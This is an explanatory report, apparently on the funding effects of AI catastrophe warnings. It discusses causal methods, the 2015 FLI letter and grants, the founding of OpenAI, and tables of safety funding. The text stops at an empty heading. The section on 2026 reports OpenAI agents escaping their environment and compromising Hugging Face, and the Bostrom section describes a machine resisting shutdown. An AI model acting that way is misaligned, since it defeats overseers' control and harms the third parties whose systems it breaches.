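# Has public talk of AI catastrophe changed funding, hiring or regulation?

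## What would count as an effect of AI risk warnings

AI risk warnings are public statements that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They include open letters, books, speeches, press coverage and campaigns, and they come from university scientists and the heads of AI companies as well as from activists. Many of them concern existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. ("Extinction risk" is the narrower term.)

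Since about 2014, the warnings have come in three surges. In 2014 and 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and an open letter called for research on making AI safe. In the spring of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter asked for a pause in training the largest models, and a one-sentence statement listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The third surge, in 2025 and 2026, began around the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and by September 2026 it included warnings from staff at the leading AI companies.

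Some technologists think public talk of AI catastrophe harms AI research. Many of those who issue or fund the warnings think it brings resources to AI safety work, meaning technical research and policy work intended to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Both groups argue mostly from examples, which are easy to find for either view.

### The claims

The damage claim is that risk warnings reduce funding, talent or freedom for AI research. Its best-known advocate is Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who said on a podcast in January 2026 that respected people with an "end of the world narrative" had "done a lot of damage", as TechSpot reported. He said gloomy messages also harm safety by "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). A few months later,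 he added that the United States will run short of software engineers if predictions of an AI apocalypse persuade graduates not to enter the field, according to Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (2026).

Huang's argument combines objections to forecasts of human extinction with objections to forecasts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. A student who avoids programming for fear of unemployment is responding to the job forecast. The Indeed hiring data that Ma cites in the same article doesn't settle whether Huang is right, because it shows rising demand for software engineers and Huang is worried about the supply.

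The investment claim is that risk warnings bring money, people and law to AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions that existential risk from AI was serious. The money went to nonprofits and grants, and it produced a supply of trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

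A third possibility, the advertising claim, is that warnings speed AI up, because saying that a technology could end the world implies that it will be extraordinarily powerful. One version of the claim concerns the founders of AI companies. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky, for two decades the most persistent voice on the danger, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most thinking tasks.) In the same post, Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping the AI company DeepMind get funded and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023).

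The other version concerns today's customers and investors. Fast Company Middle East argued that worry about safety helps companies such as OpenAI because it feeds the belief that AGI is close. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has made a similar charge against sellers of cybersecurity, asking at a Goldman Sachs conference, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reported the remark and noted that Nvidia sells more chips when AI grows and faces fewer restrictions.

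A common reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Katja Grace, a researcher, recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, that about twenty people in the southern San Francisco Bay Area were already worried in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed and six years before OpenAI. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee much the same, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. The reply refutes the idea that companies invented the danger, but not the claim that the warnings work as advertising. That claim is about how the warnings are used and what results from them, and sincere warnings can attract investors just as cynical ones can.

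These claims can all be true at once because they concern different outcomes. The same letter might lead a foundation to fund safety research, put a student off computer science and convince an investor that AI is the next great industry. The claims conflict only when they assert opposite net effects on the same outcome. For example, the warnings may have led some investors to leave capabilities research (research meant to make AI systems more capable, as opposed to safer) and others to invest more in it, but they cannot have both raised and lowered its total funding. The distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to extinction risk takes attention or money from present harms such as bias, fraud and surveillance, also concerns a separate outcome.

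### Outcomes, strong and weak

The outcomes that matter most are money committed, people employed and laws passed. A five-year pledge provides no more money than a one-year grant of the same total, and it may be counted twice if the donor announces it more than once. Staff numbers are best given in full-time equivalents, where one unit is one person's full-time work, because many researchers split their time. A bill vetoed by a governor does not count as a law, and even a law that mentions catastrophe in its preamble may not require anything related to it.

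Citations, hearings, signatures and stated opinions are weaker signs of an effect because they require little commitment. A legislator can hold a hearing on extinction without voting for any legislation, and a person can tell a pollster that AI is a grave danger but rank it below petrol prices as a concern.

When people answer a survey in ranges, the median can exaggerate a change in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a talk by Soares at Harvard University in March 2026. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The median moved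 from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which looks like a jump of twenty points because the median crossed a boundary between ranges.

The event took about an hour, so a new AI model can't explain the change, as it could for most evidence on this subject. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title, and 93% of the matched group already agreed beforehand that extinction risk should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey. The study had no comparison group, and, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. Even if the shift was entirely real, nobody knows whether any attendee went on to give money, change career or write to a representative.

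### Why timing proves little

The effect of a warning is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is called the counterfactual, and conditions before the warning are not a reliable substitute for it. If safety grants were small before a warning letter and large after it, they might have grown without the letter.

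AI was improving throughout, and this progress is a confounder, a third factor that drives both the supposed cause and the outcome. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the letter calling for a pause came eight days later. A very capable new model can alarm a scientist into signing a letter, a donor into making a grant and a senator into drafting a bill at around the same time, without any of them influencing the others.

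Causes were, if anything, harder to separate in 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved the control of AI well enough to keep going at top speed for much longer. The essay appeared during a burst of technical progress and a month after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident led OpenAI to pause part of its development work. The essay, the technical progress and the incident are all possible causes of any new safety rule dated October 2026.

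Critics of the warnings make the same inference from dates. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, observes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Kayser-Bril adds that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's words in September 2023, and that some months later she pushed to water down the EU's AI Act. The repeated wording is decent evidence that the speech drew on the statement. But the claim that extinction talk weakened the law rests on little more than the order of events, and ChatGPT's arrival and a great deal of ordinary lobbying came in the same period.

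Causation can also run the other way. The donors in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*'s account were paying for warnings, so a rise in safety funding may produce more warnings. Similarly, *Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) cites work from the 1970s on three safety laws in the US Senate, which found that *The New York Times* had followed the legislative process rather than led it.

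The order of events is only limited evidence of an effect. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019, and tested whether changes in one group's attention predicted later changes in the other's. Public attention to AI in general and to its economic promise predicted attention in Congress, but public attention to its ethical side did not. Schiff warns that methods like these can only "nod towards causation", and a common cause that reached the public a week before it reached Congress would produce the same pattern.

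### Comparing trends

One way to build a counterfactual is to extend the earlier trend. This is the interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They fitted a line to monthly hospital admissions for acute coronary events before the ban, continued it past the ban, and compared it with the admissions that followed, which were about 11% lower than expected. In a common form the model is

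Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Xₜ + β₃(t − t₀)Xₜ

where Yₜ is the outcome at time t, t₀ is the date of the event, and Xₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The old trend is β₁. The sudden jump is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope.

The main weakness is that β₂ and β₃ also include the effects of anything else that happens around t₀. This nearly rules out the method for AI warnings, since a new model is often released at the same time. The method also needs a clear starting date and an outcome that responds quickly or after a known delay. Hospital admissions fit this well, but the spring of 2023 is a poor fit because two major public statements and several other alarms came within ten weeks, and laws take years. Yearly grant totals from 2015 to 2026 would provide only twelve data points. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance what shape of change they expect, because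 someone who looks at the data first can usually find a shape that fits.

Comparing the affected series with a second one that the event did not touch is a considerable improvement on projecting the first series forward. The second series supplies what *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of such designs, describes as a "real-world" counterfactual. Difference-in-differences applies this idea by subtracting the change in a group not exposed to the event from the change in the group that was. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its kind.

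**An invented example.** Suppose that foundations give 100 million dollars a year to AI safety before an open letter and 200 million after it. A comparison field has seen the same progress in AI but had nothing to do with the letter, and its grants rise from 100 million to 170 million. Then

(200 − 100) − (170 − 100) = 30

The letter's estimated effect is 30 million of the 100 million that the safety field gained. The field would have gained the other 70 million without the letter if it had grown like the neighbouring field.

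This assumption, called parallel trends, can't be checked directly because we can't observe how safety funding would have grown without the letter. It may well be false here. A leap in AI ability gives donors a reason to fund safety that doesn't apply to the comparison field. If that alone would have added $90 million, the letter added only $10 million. The estimate can also depend on whether growth is measured in percentages or dollars. The two measures agree in the example because both fields start at $100 million. Had safety grown from $10 million to $20 million while the comparison field grew from $1,000 million to $1,700 million, the estimated effect would be a gain of 30 percentage points but a loss of $690 million.

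The method also assumes that the letter did not affect the comparison field. If it did, the calculation yields only τ₁ − τ₀, the letter's effect on safety grants minus its effect on the comparison field, even if the trends would have been parallel without the letter (Mealli and Viviens, 2025, *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*). Every row of the table below fits the invented figures exactly.

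| Letter's effect on comparison field (τ₀) | Both fields' grants without the letter | Letter's effect on safety grants (τ₁) | Estimate (τ₁ − τ₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | +30 | 30 |
| +20 | 150 | +50 | 30 |
| −30 | 200 | 0 | 30 |
| −40 | 210 | −10 | 30 |

If the letter raised interest in AI generally and brought 20 million to the comparison field, the estimate of 30 is too low. If the letter took 30 million from the comparison field, it did nothing for safety, and the apparent gain comes entirely from the comparison field's loss. In the last row, the letter reduced safety grants. All these cases are consistent with the data, and more years of the same data would not help distinguish them. This matters in practice because the most natural comparison for AI safety is research on present harms, and according to the distraction hypothesis, warnings may have drawn money away from that field.

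### Experiments

Randomisation prevents confounding because, if chance decides who receives a message, AI progress affects both groups alike. Survey experiments are the easiest randomised studies to run. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports one on American science funding. Some participants used an AI tool to write about how a policy would affect their own lives, in this case through a 14-month wait for a specialist appointment after cuts to training grants. Others read a story about a girl whose cancer treatment had worked, and a placebo group used the same tool to write about topics such as meeting a celebrity. The placebo separates the effect of the content from the novelty of writing with a machine. But the outcomes were feelings of closeness and attitudes to policy, measured within the study, and these do not show whether legislators would change funding.

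Field experiments get nearer to real behaviour. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small news outlets to publish stories on chosen subjects at randomly assigned times. Over the following week, people wrote 13,166 additional Twitter posts in the relevant policy areas. That is 62.7% of one ordinary day's volume, or roughly 9% more discussion a day over the week. This remains the clearest proof that press coverage can cause public talk. The experiment did not test whether the talk caused anything else.

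Only one of these studies dealt with AI and lawmakers directly. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than emails that only described the organisation, and emails with a story got 34% more. Engagement meant clicking on links and signing up for or attending a webinar. The emails were about ethics and technological competition, not catastrophe. The result therefore supports the view that outsiders can get legislators' attention on AI, but it does not show that extinction warnings do so or that they change votes.

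The effects of the warnings themselves seem hard to isolate. King (2019), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, lists among the usual obstacles to measuring the influence of the press that a single intervention may reach every potential subject. A letter on the front page of every newspaper leaves no unexposed group for comparison. The 2015 letter and the 2023 statement were also one-time events, and their dates were not chosen at random.

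### Following the steps, and asking the people who decided

When there is only one case, researchers can check each step from supposed cause to outcome against documents and dates, a method political scientists call process tracing. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett compares it to detective work and asks who should have told what to whom, when, and with what effect, if the explanation is true. To test whether an open letter led to a grant, a researcher would look for the date the foundation approved its budget, drafts of the grant memo, and any sign that the programme officer had planned something else.

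Some evidence can rule out an explanation. If a board approved a grant in March, and nobody outside the group drafting a letter on AI risk had heard of it before June, the letter did not cause the grant. Other evidence is a "smoking gun", which strongly supports one explanation without definitively excluding the others, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Failing to find a smoking gun does little to disprove an explanation.

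How strongly a document supports an explanation depends on how much more likely the document is under that explanation than under the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are even that a letter caused a grant. A memo citing the letter might turn up 90% of the time if the letter was the cause, but also 60% of the time if the foundation had already decided and wanted a respectable reference. Finding the memo raises the probability from 50% to only 60%. An email in which the director drops another project after reading the letter might survive in just 20% of cases where the letter was the cause, but in 1% of cases where it wasn't, so finding it raises the probability to about 95%. Citations are therefore weak evidence of influence, even when there are hundreds of them.

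Process tracing goes wrong when the researcher searches thoroughly for evidence for a favourite explanation but only briefly considers the others, or never thinks of the true one. For AI policy, the rival explanations always include AI progress, commercial lobbying and competition with China. Even a convincing explanation of one grant may not apply to others.

The simplest method is to ask the decision makers, or to read the reasons they gave at the time. They know things that outsiders don't, but they also have interests. Bennett notes that an official may want to present a programme in a good or bad light depending on party. One senator may cite a famous scientist's warning because it is a more dignified reason than a donor's request, while another who was frightened by the warning may talk only about jobs. Reasons given years later are less reliable, because people make their past decisions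 sound neater than they were.

Altman's post about Yudkowsky shows the value and the limits of such testimony. Altman was there when OpenAI began, but he wrote the post more than seven years later. Yudkowsky had been criticising him in public, and the post reads partly as a tease. Other accounts support some of it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, describes how Yudkowsky helped connect DeepMind with the investor Peter Thiel, although an introduction to an investor is not a public warning. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they spoke to Altman and Elon Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI. They have every reason to wish they had played no part in its founding, so their statement is good evidence that the contact took place, but it does not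 establish that OpenAI would not exist without them.

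## The 2015 open letter, the first safety grants and the founding of OpenAI

The first surge of warnings is the easiest of the three to trace from warning to funding, because it involved few people and a lawsuit has since made many of their emails public. It began in the summer of 2014 with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An open letter, the first open competition for AI safety grants and the founding of OpenAI followed over the next year and a half.

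### From the book to the gift

Bostrom had written about superintelligence since the 1990s, mostly for other transhumanists, people who hope that technology will let humanity outgrow its biological limits. His book reached a far larger audience. In it, he argued that a machine much cleverer than people, even one with a goal as harmless as winning a game, would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Such a machine, he wrote, might give human life no more thought than people give to ants. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) profile of Bostrom in *The New Yorker*, the book became a *New York Times* best-seller, Bill Gates recommended it and Stephen Hawking echoed its warning.

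Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). By October he was calling on governments to start regulating AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. Musk also had another source of information, since he had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build human-level AI for vision, language and movement, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk*.

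The letter came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that volunteers had launched at MIT in May 2014. In early January 2015, FLI brought about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and scholars of economics, law and ethics to a private conference in Puerto Rico. In FLI's review of the year, Conn (2015) recalls that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that nearly everyone present had signed an open letter by the end. The letter was much milder than the book. It asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and endorsed a list of research priorities. Musk then promised FLI $10 million for such research.

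In the announcement of his donation, which Siegel (2015) republished on 15 January in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. According to FLI's own account, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), seeing this agreement among researchers "moved" Musk to give.

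This is unusually direct evidence, because Musk named the cause within days and the money went to the kind of research the letter had asked for. He had already been worried in public for five months, and several small institutes would have welcomed his money in that time. The researchers' agreement is the most obvious explanation for why he gave in January.

But Musk was already sympathetic before the letter. He was an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, which helped to organise the conference. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, had paid for the conference, as CSER (2015) disclosed when it welcomed Musk's gift. Tallinn was also one of FLI's five founders, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The organisers therefore had a billionaire supporter at the conference,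 and the proposal for a grant fund apparently came from FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, or his colleagues. Musk's statement also comes from publicity by FLI, which received the money. Even if he had already made up his mind, he would have had good reason to cite the experts, because many AI researchers still thought the subject faintly ridiculous.

By Conn's account, Musk announced the gift at the end of the conference. If so, the thousands of people who eventually signed the letter, and most of the press coverage, came too late to influence him. Agreement among a few dozen invited specialists persuaded him. Without that agreement, he would probably still have given something to AI safety, though perhaps later, and perhaps to a single institute instead of through an open competition.

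Progress in AI helps to explain why the specialists agreed at all. Some years earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California to consider similar questions, and most of them were sceptical. Bart Selman, who helped to organise that meeting, told Khatchadourian that the mood had been "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Between that meeting and the one in Puerto Rico in January 2015, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, abruptly improved results in speech, translation and vision. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that a machine able to describe the content of a picture was at least twenty years away. Google announced one a month later. The researchers in Puerto Rico therefore had reasons to take the subject seriously that did not depend on Bostrom. But without the conference and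 the letter, there might have been no agreement for a donor to see.

### Thirty-seven projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its grant competition on 22 January 2015, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. They would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, an average of about $190,000 each for up to three years of work.

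These sums were small for computer science but large for AI safety. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the two established institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, at about $1 million each. Musk contributed $2 million a year for three years to the first round, about as much each year as the two institutes' combined budgets.

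A warning about extinction had helped to raise the money, but some of it paid for research on much more immediate harms. Kumar's list of winners includes a project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and three on how AI systems might learn what people want. It also includes studies of AI's economic effects, human control over weapons, and how to get AI systems to explain their decisions. Tegmark said in the same announcement that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

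Some of the 300 applications may have described existing work, because researchers need funding and someone who already worked on making software reliable could easily call that work AI safety. Who applied is a better sign of change in the field than how many did. The winners included the president of the main American association for AI research, one of its past presidents, and the president of the main international AI conference. A few years earlier, researchers of that standing had mostly avoided the topic.

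### The second donor

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that later became the largest funder of AI safety, contributed $1,186,000, about a sixth of the first round. FLI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's long account of the decision before it was published, but the account contains enough complaints about FLI to suggest that they did not remove much.

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read first-round applications with help from a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Musk's gift would provide at most $6 million for this round, and they concluded that this would leave several promising proposals unfunded. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the final panel in late June and chose a sum that would cover every proposal the panel rated among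 the strongest.

Musk's money also had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had filled the first year entirely with one-year projects, the other $4 million would have sat unused. Open Philanthropy could use its grant to pay for short projects without that problem, and its staff also persuaded some applicants to spread their projects over more years.

Open Philanthropy thought it "very unlikely" that this competition would have funded the extra projects without its grant. It thought some of them, though probably not most, were fairly likely to have found money elsewhere. This admission is credible because funders seldom volunteer that some of their money may have made no difference. If some projects would have found other funding, the grant added less than $1,186,000 to research on these questions, unless the other funders spent what they saved on similar work.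 Open Philanthropy also made the grant because it wanted the first competition of its kind to go well and feared that good applicants would lose interest in the field if they were rejected.

The warnings' effect on this grant is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, two months after the conference, but its staff had been discussing it informally for several years and would probably have funded AI safety eventually. The letter and Musk's gift helped attract Open Philanthropy's money by giving it something new to fund. It had not previously seen grants that explicitly sought out mainstream academics.

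Open Philanthropy saw some risk that any work on AI safety would draw attention to the field and provoke "counterproductive regulation", but on balance it expected such work to make bad regulation less likely. So a leading funder of safety research had considered a version of the damage claim in 2015 and decided to go ahead. It also had a reservation about quality. FLI had advised finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included rather little deep learning, the technique behind the progress that had made safety seem urgent.

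### OpenAI

The same fears helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, a laboratory for building advanced AI. In early 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

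On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he proposed a mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists this exchange among the trial exhibits. In another exhibit, from that November, Musk explained why he would give the project his time: if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief".

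This is good evidence that fear mattered, at least to Musk, because he wrote it privately, before there was any lawsuit, to someone who did not need persuading. But fear of AI could as easily have led to a campaign for regulation, and Altman and Musk did discuss a public letter on that subject, which Altman proposed to hold back until the laboratory was under way. Their reasons for building AI also depended on believing that nobody could stop it and that Google was the wrong company to get there first. The fear may have come from *Superintelligence*, but the distrust of Google came largely from elsewhere.

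Google had bought DeepMind, then probably the most ambitious AI laboratory in the world, and Musk brought it up constantly in his emails. He wanted to call the new organisation "Freemind", in contrast to DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". A decade later he testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk attributed the whole story of OpenAI to that one insult. If this private quarrel was decisive, public warnings deserve less of the credit or blame for OpenAI's founding.

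The testimony is weaker evidence than the emails. Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, so it helped his case if the founding looked motivated by fear and public spirit. Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI and that Musk was a poor fit for the company, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The verdict of 18 May 2026 doesn't show whose account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The emails also need some care, because each side's lawyers chose which ones to publicise.

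Ambition is the main rival explanation. Altman told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort", according to Fortune (2025). If his memory is right, he wanted to build AGI before he wrote that it might kill everyone, and perhaps before he had read Bostrom. However, he was recalling events from a decade earlier, and founders like to say they were early. The two motives are also compatible, because a person who already wants to build something very powerful will find it convenient to believe that somebody worse is about to build it.

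The mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Musk's draft admitted that the pay would be low compared with other offers. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers on the day of the launch, Altman reported that the new staff were in good spirits because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, and he also raised everyone's pay.

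Critics immediately raised a separate question, whether OpenAI would speed up AI. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of the launch, compared OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely with sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Someone forwarded the post to Musk as a warning, and he passed it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the objection that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup," and the founders kept building AI after accepting the objection to openness.

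Within two years OpenAI was openly competing with Google. In July 2017, in emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI the organisation needed to "have the best AI results each year", and asked for 5,000 specialised processors, up from 600. Musk insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" to be relevant beside Google, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2024). Sutskever also told Musk that a rival, DeepMind, had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that an organisation which could not compete but published its research "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance.

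However, most of OpenAI's first researchers would have worked on AI anyway. Google, Facebook and DeepMind were offering them jobs, often at higher pay, and Google had far more computing power. The early OpenAI may therefore have added fairly little to total capabilities research. It more plausibly accelerated AI in later years, especially with ChatGPT, which made it a global leader in 2022. By then Musk had left and the company had investors, so the connection to the fears of 2015 is weaker and less direct. The warnings probably made OpenAI's founding more likely, and OpenAI probably made AI progress somewhat faster, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

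In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. Musk described OpenAI as a nonprofit that was trying to make AGI safe and was "hopefully not paving the road to hell". Huang, who now says that talk of doom has damaged AI, promised OpenAI one of the first units.

### Few donors, who knew one another

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), nearly four times the $10 million he gave FLI. OpenAI also meant to do safety research, so these sums do not show how his money was split between safety and capabilities. But anyone who counts the FLI gift as a benefit of the warnings must also count the OpenAI money as an effect of them, whether that effect was good or bad.

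In a field this small, persuading one rich person could double the money available, and the people doing the persuading had close ties to the donors. Tallinn helped to found both CSER and FLI, paid for the conference and gave money to Bostrom's institute. He had also been an early investor in DeepMind, and Fortune (2020) traces his worry about AI to that experience. Bostrom was on CSER's board, according to its *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), and his institute helped to evaluate proposals for Musk's grants. These ties make the chain of causes easy to trace, but they also make it hard to separate the effect of a public letter from that of friends asking for money.

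The same approach would probably achieve less in a larger field. An extra $2 million a year matters far less once many donors are giving, and leading AI researchers' first public support for safety research can't be repeated. FLI's other letters of 2015 are a partial test of this. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed its July letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and economists and business leaders inspired by the Puerto Rico meeting wrote another on AI and the economy. In her review of the year, Conn credits neither with a donation. But neither letter was a request for research money, and neither had a willing donor at the meeting where it began.

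## Philanthropic money for AI safety, 2017 to 2026

In 2014, two institutes did nearly all the work on the dangers of superintelligence and together spent $1.75 million, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The main funders of AI safety expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. This growth is weaker evidence for the investment claim than it appears. Most of it came after the warnings of 2023, but most of the money comes from people who were worried long before then. The growth is also hard to measure because each count uses a different definition.

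### The yearly figures

The Centre estimated the 2017 total at $10.5 million, which it called "a very loose guess". It counted money in the year the work took place, not the year a donor announced the grant. It also included safety researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about $300,000 each. Under this method, a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could add about ten times as much to the total without doing any more research.

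Later counts add up grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024, but not all of it is philanthropy, since it includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI. Manifund, an online grant platform, maintains a digest called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). It lists thirteen funders, whose figures as of 1 November 2026 add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

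The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the longest unbroken series of funding totals. Jaan Tallinn, who paid for the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, has supplied most of its money. Longterm Wiki has a copy of SFF's chart for the early years. The totals include money for other causes, though AI received about 86% of the 2025 money, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The figure for its giving in a single year depends heavily on what one counts. It gave $46 million to technical research in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The *Overview* found $63.6 million for AI safety in its grant data for the same year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million, because it adds security and fieldbuilding (training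 programmes, events and career support).

| Year | All funders ($ million) | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving ($ million) | SFF, all causes ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.5 (forecast of spending) | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 2 |
| 2020 | – | – | 5 |
| 2021 | – | – | 20 |
| 2022 | – | – | 16 |
| 2023 | – | 46 (grant data) | 33 |
| 2024 | 111 | 64 (grant data) or 168 (own count) | 41 |
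| 2025 | 566 | 351 (own count) or 409 (Manifund) | 35 |
| 2026, expected | 1,852 | over 1,000 | 64 |

The apparent fivefold jump from 2024 to 2025 is mostly due to a change of definition. Using Coefficient's own count in both years, the totals are about $216 million and $508 million, so funding a little more than doubled. Even that probably exaggerates the growth, because the *Overview* leaves out Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors that directed somewhat less than $30 million in 2024.

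Giving was also growing quickly before the public warnings of 2023. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive wrote that its grants on catastrophic risks, which cover pandemics as well as AI, rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 (Berger, 2024). The same grants hardly increased in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement.

### One funder's share

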